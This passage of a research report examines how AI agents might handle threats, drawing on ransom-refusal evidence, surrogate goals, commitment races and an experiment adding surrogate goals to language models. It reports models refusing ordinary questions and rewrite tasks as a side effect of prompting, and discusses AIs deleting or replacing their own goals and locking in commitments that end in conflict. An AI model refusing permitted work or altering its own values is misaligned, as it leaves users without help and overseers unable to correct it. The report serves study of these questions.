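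The policy can't explain the whole gap. Jihadists had particular reasons to hate the United States, and Jenkins thinks vengeance accounts for many of the killings. Refusal may also change who kidnaps Americans. If it discourages kidnappers who want money, a larger share of those who remain will want to kill their hostages.

We can roughly compare the lives a concession saves with the deaths it later leads to. Loertscher and Milton found that jihadist groups executed 47% of their American hostages and 12% of other Westerners. If concessions explain all of that difference, an assumption that favors paying, each one saves 0.35 lives on average. *Understanding Ransom Kidnapping and Its Duration* (Detotto, McCannon and Vannini, 2012) cites an earlier estimate by Brandt and Sandler that each concession leads to two or three more abductions. At a 12% death rate, those would result in 0.24 to 0.36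 deaths. Paying and refusing therefore lead to about the same number of deaths, before we count any attacks the ransom finances or further concessions to free the new hostages. These figures come from different datasets and I wouldn't rest a policy on them, but they show why hostages' families and governments can disagree about the same evidence.

### Italy freezes the family's money

Italy tried to make people refuse ransom demands even when they wanted to pay. Its law of 15 March 1991 provided for freezing the assets of kidnap victims and their immediate families. According to Detotto and colleagues, the authorities could already freeze assets at their discretion, but the new law required them to do so and also restricted insurance. The freeze resembles Bob's contract with his friend, except that the state imposes it on everyone.

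Kidnapping nearly disappeared from Italy, but most of the fall came too early for the law to explain it. *Kidnappings by the 'Ndrangheta* (Barbieri and Mete, 2021), a study centred on the Calabrian mafia, shows this from the dates. Of the 688 ransom kidnappings in Italy between 1968 and 2012, 511 took place from 1974 to 1984, or about 46 a year. There were about ten a year from 1985 to 1994, and very few after that. Other writers credit the drugs trade, which offered gangs more money at less risk. Barbieri and Mete treat the law and the drugs trade as parts of a larger story, in which television made the victims' suffering a national issue and a weakened government came under pressure to act.

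The kidnapping of Cesare Casella shows how a freeze can work before any law requires it. Kidnappers seized him in Pavia in January 1988. His family paid a billion lire that August, but the kidnappers kept him, called the payment a first instalment and asked for two billion more. A magistrate then froze the relatives' accounts on his own initiative. At the next handover, on Christmas Eve 1989, armed police met the kidnappers instead of a courier, and one kidnapper was wounded and captured. Casella freed himself five weeks later, after two years in captivity. Nobody can say whether the freeze prolonged his ordeal.

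Some families also got around the law by borrowing from friends or not reporting the kidnapping. In the late 1990s Sardinian kidnappers held the businessman Giuseppe Soffiantini for 237 days and cut off part of both his ears. They had demanded ten billion lire, and The Independent's *Hostage freed* reported that they collected five billion despite the freeze.

Detotto and colleagues tested whether the law changed how long kidnappings lasted, using 134 Sardinian cases from 1960 to 2010 in which the hostage survived. In their main analysis, it made no significant difference. When they allowed for a long-term trend towards longer kidnappings, those after 1991 were significantly shorter than expected from that trend. But only about 13% of the cases came after the law, and of these a few ended within days while others lasted around 200 days. They suggest that the freeze encouraged quick "express"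 kidnappings, in which a criminal might force the victim to withdraw money from a cash machine before anyone could act, but prolonged the rest as families struggled to find money. Their direct estimate of the effect on express kidnappings is statistically significant but practically zero, so the suggestion rests mostly on the pattern in a handful of cases.

The record is also weak because a law that gives families a reason to keep quiet reduces the number of reported kidnappings even if it deters nobody, and quick kidnappings are the easiest to hide.

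Paying did not reliably save the victim either. The Irish Times' *The ransom option* counted 93 deaths in captivity since 1969, and somebody had paid a ransom in 47 of those cases. This shows that s, the chance of suffering the harm after payment, was well above zero for kidnapping, but to calculate s we would also need the number of paid ransoms that ended in release.

### Ransomware and payment bans

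Ransomware is software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can sell the key. Refusal is a weaker deterrent here than in kidnapping because the attacker has already done the damage when he makes his demand, and he can carry out his threat by doing nothing. This costs him almost nothing, so the cost that matters is that of the attack itself. In an invented example, an attack that costs $1,000, with a ransom of $100,000, is profitable if more than 1% of victims pay. A ban that reduced the share of victims who pay from 40% to 5% would cut the attacker's income by seven eighths but still leave him a profit.

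Two American states have banned ransom payments by public bodies. In 2021, North Carolina forbade state agencies and local governments to pay ransomware attackers or even communicate with them. In 2022, Florida forbade its agencies, counties and municipalities to pay. A fall in attacks on these bodies would be some evidence that the bans work. The absence of a fall would prove little, because attackers who break in wherever they find a weak password may not learn which state's law applies until they are inside, if at all.

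The British government's plan is broader. In July 2025 the Home Office said it would ban ransomware payments by public bodies, including hospitals and schools, and by operators of critical national infrastructure. Other businesses would have to notify the government before paying. The ban still needed legislation then.

Criminals should find it easier to learn that a whole sector is banned from paying ransoms than to learn whether one victim would refuse, and a hospital is easier to recognise than a traveller's nationality. Argentina's experience suggests that some attackers would target private companies instead. The ban would be harder to maintain if an attack shut down a hospital and patients began to die. If the government then allowed an exception, every later attacker would know that it might allow another.

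### What the record can tell us about an AI

The kidnapping estimates give a rough test of whether refusal prevents enough threats to be worthwhile. If concessions lead to 64% to 87% more kidnappings, then refusing leaves between 53% and 61% of the threats in place. Suppose a hundred people would threaten Bob if he paid, and 53 still do so when he refuses. Refusing costs him $530,000, while paying costs $100,000. Refusing would cost less than paying only if it cut the number of threats below ten. This comparison is unfavorable to refusal, because it sets countries that conceded fairly often against countries that conceded less often, and a target that never paid might do much better than either. But the kidnapping record shows far less prevention than an AI would need if the threatened suffering were vastly worse than the concession.

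An AI could probably make its refusal more binding and more visible than any of these governments did. But the American and Italian cases show that a threatener could still gain if the AI refuses and its owners, its users or a friendly government would meet the demand on its behalf. It would also help if AI developers adopted the same policy, as it would for countries, because threateners may not be able to tell one AI from another.

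Refusal would still not deter actors that want the suffering itself. Their counterparts in the kidnapping record are the terrorists who wanted publicity or revenge, and they are a substantial group.

Other parts of the evidence apply poorly to threats against an aligned AI. Kidnapping declined most clearly where police caught the kidnappers or destroyed their groups, and there may be no police force that could do that to a powerful AI. Governments also face hundreds of kidnappings, whereas an aligned AI might face a single decisive threat and have no later ones to discourage. Kidnappers are also limited in the harm they can do, because they have to feed and guard each hostage and lose their leverage if they kill him. A threatener with enough computing power could create suffering minds to punish one refusal, then use the same hardware to make the next demand.

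## Redirecting threats with surrogate goals

An AI that refuses threats will probably still meet some threateners that carry them out, because they misjudged the AI, committed too early or never learned of its policy. A surrogate goal is meant to redirect those threats. It is an extra goal that the AI takes as seriously as the things its principals value, but that doesn't matter to the principals themselves. The hope is that threateners will target this goal instead, so that nobody suffers when they carry out a threat.

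*Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, says Baumann coined the term "surrogate goals" in 2017, a year after Oesterheld's unpublished proposal. Baumann's example is a person, here called Bob, who cares above all about staying alive. Suppose Bob somehow makes himself care just as strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Alice, who would have threatened to kill him, now threatens to make the sphere instead. Bob is horrified and may well pay, but if he refuses and she makes it, he is still alive.

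Few people could change their goals like this, although Baumann wonders whether anger at flag burning works similarly, with the flag standing in for the country. The builders of an AI would have a better chance of giving it such a goal. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a simpler surrogate goal in an example where Alice threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements. Bob tells his AI agent to treat her burning $100 as just as bad as her spending it on the advertisements.

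The same approach works for Alice's $500 button. Bob puts an AI agent in charge of his money and tells it to treat Alice burning $500 of her own money as if Bob had lost his $10,000.

| What happens | Alice has | Bob has |
|---|---|---|
| Alice makes no threat | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| The agent pays | $11,000 | $9,000 |
| The agent refuses and Alice presses the button | $9,500 | $0 |
| The agent refuses and Alice burns $500 | $9,500 | $10,000 |

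Alice ends up with the same amount whichever threat she makes. As long as the agent is equally likely to give in to both, threatening Bob still pays if that likelihood is above one in three. But Bob loses much less when the threat is to burn money. If the agent gives in half the time and Alice always follows through, that threat costs him $500 on average, compared with $5,500 for a threat to press the button.

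The remaining $500 comes from the times when the agent pays. A surrogate goal doesn't prevent that loss or stop a threatener from using the payments to grow stronger. It also can't redirect someone who wants the harm for its own sake.

Alice has no particular reason to choose the harmless threat if both work equally well. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the agent slightly less likely to give in to threats against the original goal. If it gives in to 50% of threats to burn money and 48% of threats to press the button, Alice makes $250 on average from the first and $220 from the second, so she should prefer the first. But a threatener who hasn't heard of the surrogate goal, or doesn't understand it, will still threaten to press the button, and Bob has made the agent more likely to refuse.

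### Keeping the extra goal harmless

The agent shouldn't pursue the surrogate goal when nobody is threatening it. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine an agent that wastes resources campaigning against art installations in which people burn banknotes to protest capitalism. Baumann chose the sphere because platinum spheres of that exact size don't normally occur, and he suggests that specifying a temperature or an irregular shape could make the object even rarer.

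Even if the sphere is unlikely to be made, the AI may spend a lot to prevent it when the stakes are high. To draw threats away from extreme suffering, the AI has to mind the sphere about as much as it minds the suffering. If it would pay $1,000,000 to prevent either, then a one-in-a-thousand chance that somebody makes such a sphere out of curiosity justifies spending $1,000 on precautions. With larger stakes, the AI might want to control the world's platinum to prevent this.

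Baumann's more elegant solution is a dormant goal, which makes the AI object to the sphere only if someone creates it to carry out a threat. The AI could then ignore spheres made for other reasons. But it would have to recognise threats and distinguish them from trade, which was also the main difficulty with refusing threats.

The surrogate goal should also be independent of the original one. If Bob's surrogate goal were to prevent murder, Alice could violate both goals by killing him. Even if the goals are unrelated, she might threaten both to put more pressure on him, so Baumann prefers a surrogate goal whose violation can grow without limit. Suppose the agent counts any burning of $500 or more as a loss of $10,000. To threaten a bigger loss, Alice has to add the button, which brings the total loss to $20,000 and her total cost to $1,000. If the agent instead counts a $20 loss for every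 dollar she burns, she can threaten the same loss by burning $1,000 and doesn't need the button.

### Getting threateners to believe in it

Alice chooses her threat based on what she thinks the agent's goals are. If she thinks the surrogate goal is a ruse, she will threaten to press the button. The agent still cares about Bob's money, so it responds as it would have without the surrogate goal. Baumann points out that this leaves Bob no worse off.

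Bob could also pretend that his agent has a surrogate goal. If Alice believed him, she would threaten to burn money, and the agent would happily let her. That makes sincere announcements harder to believe. An agent with a real surrogate goal also has a reason to hide it, since anyone who learns of it can use it against the agent. Baumann therefore recommends announcing the change before making it, or building an AI with the surrogate goal from the start.

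Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* argues that credibility also conflicts with harmlessness. People learn what others value mostly by watching what they do. Someone who avoids danger every day clearly wants to live, but a well-designed agent does nothing about platinum spheres until someone threatens to make one, so its behaviour gives no sign that it cares. It could show that it cares by putting some resources into preventing spheres, but this would take those resources away from its principal's goals. Baumann hopes that builders could avoid this by making an AI's goals transparent to everyone. Transparency might also reveal the AI's other vulnerabilities, as inspections might have for the country that kept weapons inspectors out.

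### Leaving the threatener no better or worse off

Ideally, a surrogate goal would make threats neither more nor less attractive. If Alice had to burn only $200 to match the effect of a $500 button, threatening Bob would be profitable whenever his agent's chance of giving in was above one in six, down from one in three. She would eagerly use the surrogate goal, but more people would profit from threatening him.

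If she had to burn $2,000 to have the same effect, she would go back to the button. Bob could stop her by making his agent ignore the button as well, but then the change would cost threateners money. Baumann warns that threateners might punish such changes to discourage them, and would aim the punishment at the original goal, because only that could deter someone who hadn't yet adopted the surrogate. He recommends introducing a neutral surrogate goal before trying a firm policy of refusal, so that any punishment for refusing falls on the surrogate.

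Getting the balance right is difficult because the feasibility of a threat depends on who makes it and can change over time. Baumann's sphere would weigh nearly 900 kg, and few extortionists have that much platinum. A mining company might find the sphere easy to make, and could melt it down and sell the metal afterwards. New mining technology could make it easy for everyone. Casting a sphere is also legal, unlike making a death threat. Baumann suggests a rule that assigns a different surrogate goal to each set of circumstances, so that threats against the surrogate are always about as feasible as threats against the original goal.

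Burning money avoids some of these problems because Alice spends the same number of dollars either way. But her total loss also depends on how other people react, which Bob can't easily observe.

### A threatener with private costs

*Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models a case where only the threatener, Alice, knows whether she would gain anything by carrying out her threat after the target, Bob, refuses. Her threat can be credible because Bob can't rule out that she would carry it out.

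Let θO be Alice's payoff from carrying out a threat against the original goal and θS her payoff from carrying out one against the surrogate. Baumann assumes that she fully believes in the surrogate goal. She threatens the surrogate if θS is greater than θO, and otherwise she threatens the original. In this report's notation, each threat leads to execution with probability (1 − p) × q, so the surrogate goal saves Bob an average of

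(1 − p) × q × h × P(θS > θO)

The last factor is the chance that Alice finds the surrogate the better target.

Bob can raise that chance by making the surrogate cheaper for Alice to violate. But Alice then loses less if talks fail, so she can hold out for more. Baumann estimates this effect with the Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule for how two parties divide the gains from agreeing. Under this rule, if the threat is fully credible, Alice's demand rises by 50 cents for every dollar the surrogate saves her.

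Baumann assumes that each payoff follows a bell curve around its average. The table applies his formulas to invented sums of money. In it, each payoff has a standard deviation of $100, Alice always follows through, and the agent refuses one threat in ten.

| Average saving to Alice from using the surrogate | Chance that she uses it | Harm avoided per threat | Bargaining loss per threat |
|---|---|---|---|
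| $0 | 50% | $500 | $28 |
| $100 | 76% | $760 | $60 |
| $200 | 92% | $921 | $103 |
| $300 | 98% | $983 | $150 |
| $400 | 99.8% | $998 | $200 |

Of these options, Bob does best with a saving of $300. If Alice had no private information, he would need to offer her only a tiny saving. If his agent refused only one threat in a thousand, the surrogate could prevent at most $10 of harm per threat, and it would cost more than it saved in every row.

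In the model, surrogate goals are favoured when the harm is extreme, because the bargaining loss depends on the threatener's savings and not on how bad the harm is. With $1,000,000 of suffering at stake and the same refusal rate, a saving of $300 would still leave about $1,700 of expected harm per threat, so it would be worth making the surrogate even cheaper. But the model covers only one threat that Alice has already decided to make, and leaves out the additional people who would start making threats because the surrogate is cheap.

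### When several agents share a goal

If several AIs that care about preventing suffering each adopted a different surrogate goal, a threatener would have to threaten to violate all of those goals to pressure the whole group, but a single threat to create suffering would still pressure them all. Baumann's example is a family in which everyone wants one member to live. Even if each relative dislikes a different object, a death threat may remain the most efficient way to pressure the whole family.

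Sharing a surrogate goal causes problems when the original goals overlap only partly. Suppose Bob and a stranger both adopt the goal of preventing the same sphere from being made, though Bob values the stranger's life only slightly. If Alice threatens to make the sphere, she puts as much pressure on Bob as on the stranger, even if she would otherwise have threatened only the stranger.

Baumann's solution is to assign surrogate goals in a way that preserves how close together or far apart the original goals were. Every agent would have to use the same scheme. Since the choice of surrogate is arbitrary, it is unclear how agents that can't communicate would settle on one. Some might also cheat by choosing an unusual surrogate that few threateners target, or a common one whose other holders are powerful enough to suppress threats.

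### Why principals might stop taking it seriously

When Alice threatens to burn her own money, Bob would like his agent to ignore her, because paying would cost him $1,000 and the burning would cost him nothing. He is therefore always tempted to interfere, but the scheme protects him only if the agent takes the threat as seriously as he would take a real one.

Suppose many people in Bob's town have agents like his, and Alice can't inspect any of them. She threatens to burn money because enough of the agents would pay. Someone whose agent secretly ignores such threats does better than their neighbours, so the neighbours copy them. Once fewer than a third of the agents would pay, threatening to burn money is no longer worthwhile, and threateners go back to threatening to press buttons. The agents that ignored the harmless threats were therefore safe only while enough of the others took those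 threats seriously.

Threateners might change their behaviour as well. Alice may be ashamed to ruin Bob but not to burn her own cash, and neighbours who would have punished her for ruining him may not care if she burns it. People who would never have made a real threat could start making harmless ones. Some would be paid, so targets could lose more overall even as executed threats did less damage.

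If Alice could inspect each agent, she could threaten to burn money when the agent would give in to that threat, and to press the button when it wouldn't. An agent that ignored its surrogate goal would then face the danger the goal was meant to remove. But an AI transparent enough for this could probably also prove that it never gives in to any threat, which would deter a calculating threatener. So surrogate goals may add little once agents can prove their policies to each other.

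Surrogate goals add most when refusal fails. A committed threatener might burn its money instead of causing suffering, provided it learned of the surrogate before committing. Oesterheld and colleagues add that, unlike a commitment never to give in, a surrogate goal does not leave the threatener worse off. Bob also does not have to work out whether Alice is likely to threaten him or how strong her position is, as he would if he offered to pay her to leave him alone. For these reasons, surrogate goals belong to a wider class of changes to bargaining called safe Pareto improvements, which are meant to leave every party at least as well off.

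### Whether the AI would keep the goal

Eliezer Yudkowsky independently considered a similar idea while thinking about a different danger. In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, he uses the term "hyperexistential risk" for the risk of an outcome worse than an AI quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. He argues that an AI's design should be widely separated from any design that could lead to such an outcome. An AI that contained a complete description of human values could violate this principle, because a fault that reversed its aims would make it pursue whatever people consider worst.

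A surrogate goal could make a platinum sphere the worst thing in the AI's value system, so that an AI with reversed aims would make platinum spheres. But as Baumann reports, Yudkowsky argues that this fix fails because the new values are not consistent under reflection. An AI that now cares about spheres has the same reason to protect them from threats as it once had to protect people, so it might replace them with another surrogate, or delete the surrogate goal so that nobody could use it for extortion.

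Deleting the surrogate goal looks more dangerous, because it leaves the original goal exposed to threats again. Changing the surrogate goal from spheres to cubes would keep people safe as long as threateners knew about the change. Any who didn't might decide that harming people was the only threat sure to work.

Baumann replies that the AI could commit itself to its new values, for instance by caring about keeping them as an end in itself. He concedes that it is unclear how to build such a commitment, and that making changes impossible could block changes that are desirable for other reasons. He also suggests that an updateless agent wouldn't need to change its values, so it would have no surrogate goal to delete. It could see that the best policy for protecting people is to respond to threats about spheres as if it cared about spheres, and then follow that policy.

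This is a reasonable answer for threats, but it doesn't help with reversed aims. The spheres appear only in the updateless agent's policy. Its values still rank extreme suffering as the worst outcome, so reversing those values would be as dangerous as before.

Baumann also describes a more ambitious surrogate goal, whose violation would be good by the original values. If Bob's agent were averse to Alice giving $500 to a hospital, she would fund medical care by carrying out her threat. He considers this variant particularly brittle. The goal would have to be dormant, or the agent would routinely obstruct hospitals.

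### Capping the loss or limiting the acts

The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong has proposed cutting off the utility function at a certain level, so that no outcome counts as worse than that. This would limit how large a threat could usefully be. Suppose Bob's agent counts no loss as worse than $2,000. To collect $1,000, Alice needs the agent to think she is at least 50% likely to follow through, compared with 10% without the cap, and she can never get more than $2,000. If the cap were below $1,000, the agent would always refuse her demand.

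The cap doesn't make an executed threat any less harmful. If Alice presses the button, Bob still loses everything. A cap would also leave an AI that cares about suffering with no reason to prevent any suffering beyond the limit, even from disasters unrelated to threats. A surrogate goal leaves the AI's concern for suffering intact. The two could also be combined by capping how much the AI responds to threats of suffering, but not how much it responds to threats against the surrogate. Anyone who wanted to make a bigger threat would then have to make the harmless one, against the surrogate.

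Armstrong has a separate proposal for the case where an AI's aims are reversed. The designer picks two excellent outcomes and gives one a value of 1, the other a value of −1, and everything else 0. Both maximising and minimising this function should then lead to an excellent outcome, given certain assumptions about the combinations of possible worlds the AI can bring about and their probabilities. But such an AI would care about suffering only when it affected the chance of reaching the outcome with a value of 1, and a threatener could still gain leverage by threatening to block that outcome.

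A different approach limits what the AI itself may do without making it responsible for everything that happens. If the AI's only rule about suffering is never to cause it, letting a threatener cause some would not break the rule, so the threat "pay me or I will create suffering minds" would give it no reason to pay. But the AI would also do nothing about suffering that it could easily prevent, and most people would want an aligned AI to care about that suffering.

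Under Anthropic's 2026 constitution for its Claude models, the hard constraints restrict Claude's own actions and are not goals for it to promote. For example, they forbid Claude to help with a bioweapons attack, but they don't require it to do whatever would prevent one. If Claude follows them, a threatener can't force it to help build a weapon by threatening to build two others. The threatener could still demand money. Paying doesn't in itself break a rule against helping with weapons, and an AI that also weighs harms in the ordinary way might decide to pay.

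### Testing surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can follow a surrogate goal. They know of no earlier experiments on the subject. They wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help, and people checked each one twice and corrected most. In one, a fraudulent company called ScamCo tells a restaurant owner to buy an overpriced business directory listing. In the ordinary version, it threatens to spread damaging rumours about his restaurant. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn as much of its own money as the rumours would have cost it. Each scenario also has a pointless version, with a threat such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas. The model has to say whether the target should give in.

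The researchers first had to get the models to respond to threats in a way that allowed a useful comparison. In early trials, some models seemed inclined never to give in, which would have made the surrogate goal trivial to implement because the agent would refuse everything. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to ordinary ones. The researchers think this may be because threats that look pointless in a model's training text usually turn out to matter. If someone in such a text threatens to bake nine loaves of extremely salty bread, the other person probably has a reason to hate that.

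They therefore told the models to maximise expected utility for the user, give in to highly effective threats and ignore pointless ones. These instructions make the experiment possible, but they also mean that it measures how well a surrogate goal preserves behaviour the researchers had partly produced themselves. It provides little evidence of how the models would respond to threats without those instructions.

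They compared three main ways of adding the surrogate goal:

- **Prompting:** A single prompt explains surrogate goals and gives examples of ordinary threats, surrogate threats and harmless remarks.
- **Fine-tuning:** Further training teaches GPT-3.5 to respond to surrogate threats as it would to ordinary ones. The researchers trained it on 69 scenarios and tested it on the other 32.
- **Three-step scaffolding:** A program calls the model three times. The first call detects a surrogate threat, the second rewrites it as an ordinary threat, and the third responds to the rewritten version.

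The three calls share no memory, so the model that decides whether to give in doesn't know that the real threat was harmless. The researchers worried that knowing this would make the model less willing to give in. Bob faces the same temptation, but the program removes it for the model by withholding the information.

To estimate how often a model gives in, they sampled 20 responses per scenario. If a model declined to answer, they tried again up to 20 times for each response, and they dropped any scenario that still had fewer than 20 answers. They then squared the difference between the model's original chance of giving in to the ordinary threat and its new chance of giving in to the surrogate threat, and averaged the result over the scenarios.

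Small samples exaggerate this error. If a model gave in half the time to both threats, two sets of 20 responses would typically differ by about 16 percentage points. The researchers corrected for this by subtracting an estimate of the random variation. The corrected error can be slightly negative if the samples differ by less than expected by chance. A true error of 0.001 corresponds to a typical difference of about 3 percentage points.

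Fine-tuning matched the original responses best, three-step scaffolding came a close second, and prompting did much worse. This ranking was the same across the language models. Fine-tuning and scaffolding also left responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged, while prompting altered them noticeably. On pointless threats, scaffolding did well with every model and fine-tuning generally did well, but the effect of prompting varied by model. Surprisingly, GPT-3.5 learned better from its own responses than from the more capable GPT-4's.

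The researchers also tested whether the methods changed the models' behaviour when nobody makes a threat, using 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn. In 266 of them somebody plans to burn it, and in the other 950 it would burn by accident. Scaffolding changed the chance that a model would act to save the money by at most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. Prompting changed it by a bit over 5 points when the model reasoned before answering and by more than 10 when it didn't, and the researchers imagine that the larger change would be unacceptable in most circumstances. Fine-tuning changed it by about 9 points. Fine-tuning produced the most accurate responses to threats, but it had larger side effects than scaffolding, which the researchers favour overall.

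Refusals affected several results. GPT-3.5 declined to rewrite threats so often that the researchers got usable answers to only 55 of the 101 scenarios with three-step scaffolding. Claude 3 Opus did much worse on standard ability tests when given the single prompt, apparently mostly because it refused more questions. GPT-4's scores held up, but with the same prompt it refused far more often when asked whether it agreed with statements about values and personality. It would be hard to persuade anyone deploying an agent to adopt a safety measure that makes it refuse ordinary work.

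The scenarios are also simpler than real threats. The agent can only give in or refuse, and every surrogate threat has an obvious ordinary counterpart. If David could answer the rumours with an advertising campaign, it is unclear what the equivalent response to burning money would be. A real threat might also affect a third party whom the surrogate threat would not. The researchers suggest measuring how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat. That would also add a threatener that examines the agent, decides whether to believe in its surrogate goal and chooses what to threaten, which the experiment lacks.

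Although the paper appeared in April 2026, the models date from 2023 and 2024, and the researchers did the fine-tuning in April 2024. Newer models might follow a complicated instruction more reliably, which would make the single prompt more useful. They might also be better at noticing that a threat to burn money wouldn't harm their user. The Center on Long-Term Risk has started work on newer tests. *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) sets out a plan for checking whether models reason or behave in ways that would obstruct safe Pareto improvements, and identifies which failures would count as unambiguously bad.

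## Avoiding clashes between commitments

A surrogate goal can redirect a threat, and a policy of refusal can deter one, only if the threatener learns of it before committing. Suppose Alice has rigged her button to go off at noon unless Bob pays her $1,000, and Bob has signed a contract that stops him from paying. Either commitment would have worked against someone who was still free to choose. Because both are committed, the button goes off, and Bob loses $10,000 and Alice loses $500.

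Anyone who foresees this has a reason to commit before the other side does. In *The Commitment Races problem*, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) describes how this can lead to a commitment race, in which each agent gains by committing before it learns what the others have committed to, so all of them commit sooner than is wise. He calls his claims strong but weakly held, and isn't certain that the problem is a big one.

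### Why it pays to commit early

Kokotajlo's argument is about consequentialists, a term he uses more narrowly than usual for agents that choose only by the expected consequences of their current options, regardless of how those options came about. If threatened, such an agent won't refuse to comply merely because the threatener behaved badly.

He calls such agents both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone who might give in and won't retaliate, and they give in to credible threats unless the damage to their reputation would be worse. Whoever commits first can therefore control what the others do. In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws her steering wheel out of the window wins, as long as the other driver can still swerve.

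Reputation limits this among people. Even a consequentialist child won't hand over his lunch money if that would invite much more bullying. Kokotajlo expects reputation to restrain AIs less, partly because an AI may not believe it lives among other powerful agents who would exploit any sign of weakness. An AI could also make a devastating commitment just by altering its own code, which people can't do. A friend of Kokotajlo's used to threaten, as a toddler, to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but luckily she couldn't bind herself to do it.

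Whether a commitment is "early" here depends on how much the agent knows about the others when it binds itself, not on the date. Suppose Bob makes his plans in 2040, after correctly predicting that Alice will bind herself to a threat in 2050. If he is a consequentialist, he treats her commitment as a fact and sets aside $1,000 to pay her. Alice has in effect moved first, although she acts ten years later.

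Learning about other agents before committing is therefore dangerous, but so is committing in ignorance. Kokotajlo argues that even an advanced AI might fail to foresee and avoid a disastrous commitment, because the pressure to commit early acts on it before it has done the thinking that would make it wise. All the agents would do better if everyone learned more first, but each gains if it stops learning sooner than the others.

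### Two ways to end up in a war

Anthony DiGiovanni leads the Center on Long-Term Risk's work on preventing clashes between commitments. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource. Each AI needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before finding out that their demands add up to 120%.

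Some invented payoffs show why they might take the risk. Say that two AIs with no commitments split the resource equally. If only one has locked in its demand, the other accepts 40%. If both have, they fight and destroy everything. Let r be the chance that the other AI has locked in. Locking in is then better on average if

60 × (1 − r) > 50 × (1 − r) + 40 × r

which holds when r is below 20%. If each AI locks in exactly one time in five, neither can do better by changing its policy, and they destroy the resource 4% of the time. Neither AI has made a mistake in its calculations.

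Two AIs could try to avoid a clash by making their commitments conditional, with each demanding 60% unless it finds that the other has made an incompatible demand. But DiGiovanni points out that an AI known to back down in this way gives others a reason to make high demands, so it may prefer to keep its commitment unconditional.

In Kokotajlo's example, the commitments are meant to be defensive. Two AIs think for a while about game theory, and each modifies itself to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies it. One counts any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as its standard. They meet many years later and end up in all-out war.

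The two standards can differ a lot. Suppose Alice and Bob are AIs that have to divide 100 units of computing power. Alice can use all of it, but Bob has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution maximises the product of their gains, so each gets 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could gain, so Alice gets about 67 and Bob about 33. If Alice follows Kalai–Smorodinsky and Bob follows Nash, she asks for 67, he asks for 50, and each sees the other's request as bullying. Each then punishes the other for a request that the other considers fair. A policy of punishing extortion can go wrong in the same way if two AIs draw the line between threats and offers differently.

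### Threats between agents that never meet

Agents could also clash without exchanging a message. In acausal bargaining, each side reasons about what the other would do, but nothing it does affects the other. Suppose Bob is an aligned AI, and Alice is an AI so far away that no signal can travel between them. Alice commits to creating suffering minds where she is unless she predicts that Bob will devote a tenth of his resources to computing digits of pi, a computation she values wherever it happens.

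For a threat like this to work, Bob has to care about suffering he will never observe and be able to produce something Alice wants. He also has to model her closely enough to know what she demands and whether she would carry out the threat. Alice can't see whether he complies, so she has to predict it, and her prediction must depend on his actual policy, not just on what AIs are usually like. If Bob has only a vague idea of who might be out there, he can just as easily imagine an AI that threatens the same harm unless he stops computing digits of pi, and he can't comply with both demands.

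Nobody knows whether agents could meet these requirements. If they could, Kokotajlo thinks the race would be especially intense. Many agents would observe one another's thoughts, so bluffing would be impossible, and each would feel constant pressure to commit before thinking further.

One proposed defence is for Bob not to model Alice. If he never works out what she would demand, his behaviour can't depend on it, and if she predicts this, she gains nothing by threatening him. Kokotajlo has suggested that an AI could adopt such a rule early on. The AI would keep learning about the world but avoid thinking in detail about what hostile agents might commit to until it had found a bargaining strategy with good properties.

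The defence fails if Alice has already committed herself based on a guess about AIs like Bob. It could also make Bob miss mutually beneficial trades. Yudkowsky thinks an agent should never need to remain ignorant. If the best policy is to ignore threats, an updateless Bob can study Alice closely and still refuse to give in. On this view, avoiding knowledge helps only agents that can't rely on themselves to refuse. The first advanced AIs may well be such agents.

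### Whether sensible agents would race

Yudkowsky also doubts that sensible agents would get into commitment races. He thinks races happen only if agents respond foolishly to someone who appears committed. A sensible agent would concede to an unfair demand just rarely enough to make the demand unprofitable, whether or not the other side had committed first. He is especially suspicious of any argument that the agent with less computing power would win most of the money because it stopped thinking first.

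Kokotajlo agrees that truly rational agents would probably handle these cases well, but he is less sure about the AIs that people will build. The best-known theories of rational choice are consequentialist in his sense, and developers might build an AI to follow one of them. An AI might also pick up such reasoning early in its development and get caught in a commitment race before it could modify itself to reason better.

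Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, doubts that anyone has a solution even in theory. He has worked on the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress. Yudkowsky has explained what he would do in one simple game, but Dai doesn't know how to turn that into a general decision theory, even an informal one. Dai finds it just as plausible that every agent will try to win the race by being as clever as it can, perhaps with some trading and cooperation. He also points out that people often give in to threats, including empty ones, and that an AI that learned from people might do the same.

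DiGiovanni objects that the threatener may have committed before it knew the target's policy, when it reasonably thought that most targets would give in. It might also have resolved never to revise its demand, because a threatener known to revise its demands would lose bargaining power.

In their exchange, Kokotajlo and DiGiovanni mostly agreed on this point. A target that never gives in can't be exploited, but it can still be badly hurt. How much that matters depends on how many threateners have already committed themselves. DiGiovanni expects such commitments to be rare, since an agent would probably make one only if it had unusual values and little to lose. But he notes that nobody knows what misaligned AIs might prefer. Kokotajlo adds that a race could discourage bullies. If many agents have learned or evolved defences against exploitation, a ruthless policy wastes resources and starts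 fights, and others may gang up on the agent that follows it.

This supports Yudkowsky's view of how a single AI should respond to a threatener that can still change its mind. DiGiovanni's objection is stronger for suffering risks, because even rare mistakes matter when the harm is extreme.

### Why updatelessness doesn't settle it

An updateless agent doesn't have to adapt to commitments that others made first. Kokotajlo still sees becoming updateless as a way of taking part in the race rather than a way out of it, because the agent makes a great many commitments at once. He once resolved to be updateless himself, and is now glad that he had no way to bind himself to it.

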